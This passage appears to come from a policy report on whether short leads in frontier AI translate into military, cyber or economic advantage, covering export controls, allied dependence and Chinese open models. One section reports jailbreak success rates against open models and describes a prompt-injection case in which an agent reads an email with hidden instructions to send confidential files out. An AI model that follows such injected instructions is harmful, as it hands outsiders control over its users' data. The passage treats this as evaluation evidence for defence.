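Numbers can also outweigh quality. Suppose a better model raises the share of drones that hit their target from 40% to 60%. An army with 1,000 of the better drones would score 600 hits, while one with 3,000 of the older kind would score 1,200. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) lists industrial scale among China's strengths, so China might be able to make up for weaker models by building more drones.

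A country that is behind in models can still be the first to have a new weapon. Suppose the United States takes 24 months to turn a new model's drone design into drones that trained soldiers can use, and China takes 16. If China gets an equally good model six months after the United States does, it will have its drones in month 22, two months before the United States.

People who put more weight on the lead reply that AI will speed up this work too. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten research in computer chips and new materials, and CNAS lists greater productive capacity as one way AGI could add to a country's power. If AI halved the time needed in both countries, the United States would have its drones in month 12 and China in month 14, so the United States would now be first with the same six-month lead in models. As both countries get faster at putting designs into service, the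 military lead gets closer to the lead in models.

This reply depends on AI speeding up more than design. If design took 6 of the 24 months and AI eliminated that time, the other 18 months would remain. Robots could speed up manufacturing, but Negele and colleagues found in late 2025 that AI had progressed more slowly on physical tasks than on mental ones, and that impressive robot demonstrations often relied on a human operator. AI also can't by itself change the laws and budgets that govern military purchases.

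Software for weapons already in service is the main exception. Anthropic's estimate that a new ability takes weeks to put into use is more plausible here, and the company says the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. A six-month lead matters much more for an update that takes one month than for a new weapon that takes 24. But a small drone can't carry the servers that a frontier model needs, so an army would have to use the large model to train a smaller one, or rely on a radio link that the enemy might jam.

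A lead of a few months in AI is more likely to give a state an advantage in hacking and intelligence than in tanks or ships. It could still affect a conventional war, for example if hackers disabled an army's supply system just before an attack. Against a nuclear power, the leading state would also have to worry about retaliation.

### Acting on a lead that nobody can measure

Governments may have to decide how to respond before they know what a lead is worth. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of "Two Moonshots", an exercise in which RAND researchers tested how people might do this. Participants advised an imaginary US president. In the scenario, US intelligence first reported that the Chinese Communist Party planned to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that it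 considered AGI, and asked for government support.

The participants could not easily tell whether the Chinese timetable or the company's claim was realistic. They disagreed about how China could harm the United States if it reached AGI first, and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether getting there first would give a country a lasting advantage. Those who expected such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about AGI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

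The exercise can't show whether coming first is decisive, because the participants brought their own views on that. It does suggest that a government's response would depend heavily on a technical judgment it is badly prepared to make. The company asking for support would also have a reason to exaggerate.

CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. If the lag stays at about five months, the third phase might last only that long, and the leader would have to recognise it and act before it ended. CNAS warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or in secret. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers, examines whether the greatest danger comes from the uncertain period before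 AGI or from the race itself.

### A rival, an ally and a borrower

Being behind means different things for different states. China has its own laboratories, while many American allies rent access to American models. Other states, and some of those allies, build on open Chinese models.

| Position | What the state controls | Its main weakness | What others could take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival some months behind | Its own models and laboratories | A period of exposure after each new advance | Foreign chips |
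| An ally that rents the frontier | Its own data and software | It needs another government's permission | The best models, overnight |
| A state that builds on a rival's open models | The copies it has downloaded | The flaws of models it did not train | Future versions |

The rival has the most to fear from a new hacking model, because the leader is least likely to share it with them. But the rival's disadvantage is mostly temporary, since it can build a similar model some months later. Until then, it can copy the leader's methods, disconnect its most important systems from the internet or focus on using the models it already has. The United States might do the same if it fell behind. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology in case China gets it first.

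The temporary disadvantage would become serious if each advance arrived before the rival had recovered from the last one. If a new hacking ability appeared every 12 months and China lagged by five months, it would be exposed for five months of each year. If one appeared every four months, China would always be behind on at least one.

### When an ally loses access

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and led it to shut off Fable for everyone. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the law and security publication Lawfare, described the government's growing control over releases as a licensing system in practice.

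For ordinary office work, 19 days without the best model is tolerable. Suppose a ministry gets 30% more done with a rented frontier model and 20% more with an older open model on its own servers. Renting would still raise its annual output by about 28% if the ministry lost access for 19 days every year. The older model would be the better choice only if the interruptions totaled more than four months a year. If the ministry kept the older model as a spare, it would gain more than 29%.

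Averages are less useful for defence, because an ally might lose access when it most needs a model. Washington could withdraw the model during a trade dispute, or during a war if American agencies needed the computing capacity. An air force that relied on the model to plan its flights would then have to change its methods during a crisis. The threat of withdrawal alone might make the ally give way in a dispute.

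Many governments want to reduce this risk. In February, four months before the withdrawal, Lawfare (2026) reported that many countries were developing their own AI partly in case Washington changed the rules or used their dependence against them. A CNAS index lists 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China (*Open Weights and Sovereign AI*). Some governments train models from scratch, and others build on open models such as Llama (United States), Mistral (France) or Qwen (China).

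Building a complete alternative to foreign AI would be expensive even for rich countries. Negele and colleagues found that Europe had only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and that its companies' models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. They warn that Europe might have to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI and becoming economically and strategically marginal. To avoid this, Europe would need both better models and the chips to run them.

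Allies still have some protection because American companies want their business and the US government wants the world to use American technology. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), published in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, describes an unresolved debate in Washington over how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open models in the US, and how to get other countries to use American AI. Tighter control over access would make the last of these harder.

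### Building on a rival's models

Open models protect their users from suddenly losing access, and Cheung and Wang explain that Beijing values them for this reason. Officials can use an open model offline and train it further on classified data. Even a closed Chinese model would leave them dependent on a company that could cut them off.

But a foreign government that downloads the model also gets its weaknesses, and different weaknesses affect different people. Weak safeguards mostly endanger potential victims of misuse. A hospital that uses GLM-5.3 to summarise records isn't put at risk by the weak safeguards on its own copy, but hackers could download the model too and use it to attack the hospital. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai,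 but government testers have found similar problems. When they used a common technique for getting past safeguards, an older DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

Even strong safeguards might not last long, because anyone with the weights can alter the model to remove them. A laboratory that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and fix its safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses those options for every copy.

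Security weaknesses can harm the user directly. Suppose a ministry's AI agent reads an email containing hidden instructions to send confidential files to a stranger. If it follows them, an outsider has hijacked the agent without breaking into the ministry's computers. Remler reports that agents using DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those using American models.

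That figure doesn't apply to all Chinese models. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. Against attacks designed specifically for it, the model did better than other open models but worse than the American closed models. A government should therefore test each version instead of judging it by its country of origin. It should also test whether the model follows instructions, since Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored them.

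Censorship matters most when people use a model to learn about politics or history, such as when schoolchildren ask about Taiwan. It would seldom affect a model that checks customs forms. Chinese rules require public AI services to reflect "socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that undermines the state. Remler finds that Chinese models follow the Party's ideology more closely with each generation. A government can train a downloaded model to answer differently, though it might not notice everything the model leaves out.

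Where the model runs also matters. A ministry that uses a Chinese company's online service, rather than running its own copy of the model, sends its data to that company, and Remler notes that Chinese law requires organisations to help the intelligence services. Advice to avoid Chinese AI often omits this distinction.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns in *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* that if Europe adopts Chinese open models uncritically, it will only exchange one dependency for another. Europe would depend on China for new versions, but it could keep using the models it had already downloaded.

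### Beijing can stop supplying new models

The supply of Chinese open models depends on a government that is reconsidering how much it wants to give away. Cheung and Wang describe growing support in China for "tiered governance", under which companies could freely publish basic models but would face more control over stronger ones. Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, proposed three tiers in May:

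- Companies would register basic and general-purpose technology with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Companies would generally not publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

This was only a proposal at the time, but in October the government published something similar. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes a draft export list with 23 new entries for AI. China would ban exports of core technology from models trained on its most sensitive data, and from AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. It would also ban exports of AI technology for writing malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.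 A researcher quoted in the newspaper summarised the system as prohibiting exports of "core" large models and restricting exports of "important" ones.

The draft exempts technology already released as open source, so countries could keep using the models they have. But it is unclear whether a company could avoid the controls by publishing a new model, or would need permission first. The Commerce Ministry describes the revision as routine and says it isn't aimed at any country. Public comments closed on November 15.

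Under the rules, a Chinese company would also be exporting a restricted model if it sent the model abroad for a customer to run, but not if it sold access through a website or app. Foreign governments could then get China's best models only as a service that Beijing or the company could cut off, a risk that many of them chose open models to escape.

Beijing has reasons both to restrict open releases and to allow them. CNAS notes that President Xi's July speech encouraged open source but also called for early warning systems to keep AI secure. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights adds little danger for China, because few people have the computers to run the largest models at scale and the United States already has better models. That argument would weaken if Chinese models took the lead. Even without a government order, ByteDance already keeps its main model, Doubao,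 closed, and Alibaba does the same with some of its strongest Qwen models.

The loss would grow slowly if new open models stopped arriving. Assuming ability keeps doubling every seven months, the best model would go from about 1.5 times as capable as an open model four months behind it to nearly 5 times as capable after a year without a new open version. A country that relied on the open model could still process tax returns as before, but its network defenders would fall further behind attackers with newer models.

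A state that falls behind would have time to find another supplier, though switching may be difficult. Lawfare compares open models with the cheap telecoms equipment that China sold to developing countries 20 years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. Lawfare predicts that the technology around the models will create similar dependence. Replacing a model should be easier than replacing thousands of phone masts if the country has kept its data and software compatible with other models.

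### Testing whether a lead becomes a military one

Some of the disagreement about military power is about things governments could measure, starting with the time between a model's release and its routine use by a military unit or intelligence agency. If the United States takes two years and China takes one, a six-month American lead in models will give little advantage in the field, but the lead will matter far more if both take a month.

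AISI and CAISI could also run simulated attacks on networks with active defenders. They would give the attackers the newest model and the defenders one six months older, then swap the models and compare the results. They could repeat the test with more copies of the older model to separate the effect of ability from the effect of numbers. If defenders with the older model usually held out, a short lead would be less dangerous than the results from undefended networks suggest.

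For hacking, Anthropic's partners could report how many of the 10,000 flaws they had fixed by the day GLM-5.3's weights came out, and how many of those fixes users had installed. Investigators could record which models attackers used, when known. A rise in successful attacks on unpatched systems after each open release would show that the preparation time was too short.

The effect of an AI lead is harder to test in conventional war, but armies already use AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. Researchers with access to military records could compare units that had similar drones, training and supplies but received new software at different times. If units with six-month-old software did nearly as well as the others, factories and training would matter more than a short lead. If they did much worse, and the difference grew with each generation of models, a lead of months would give a military advantage.
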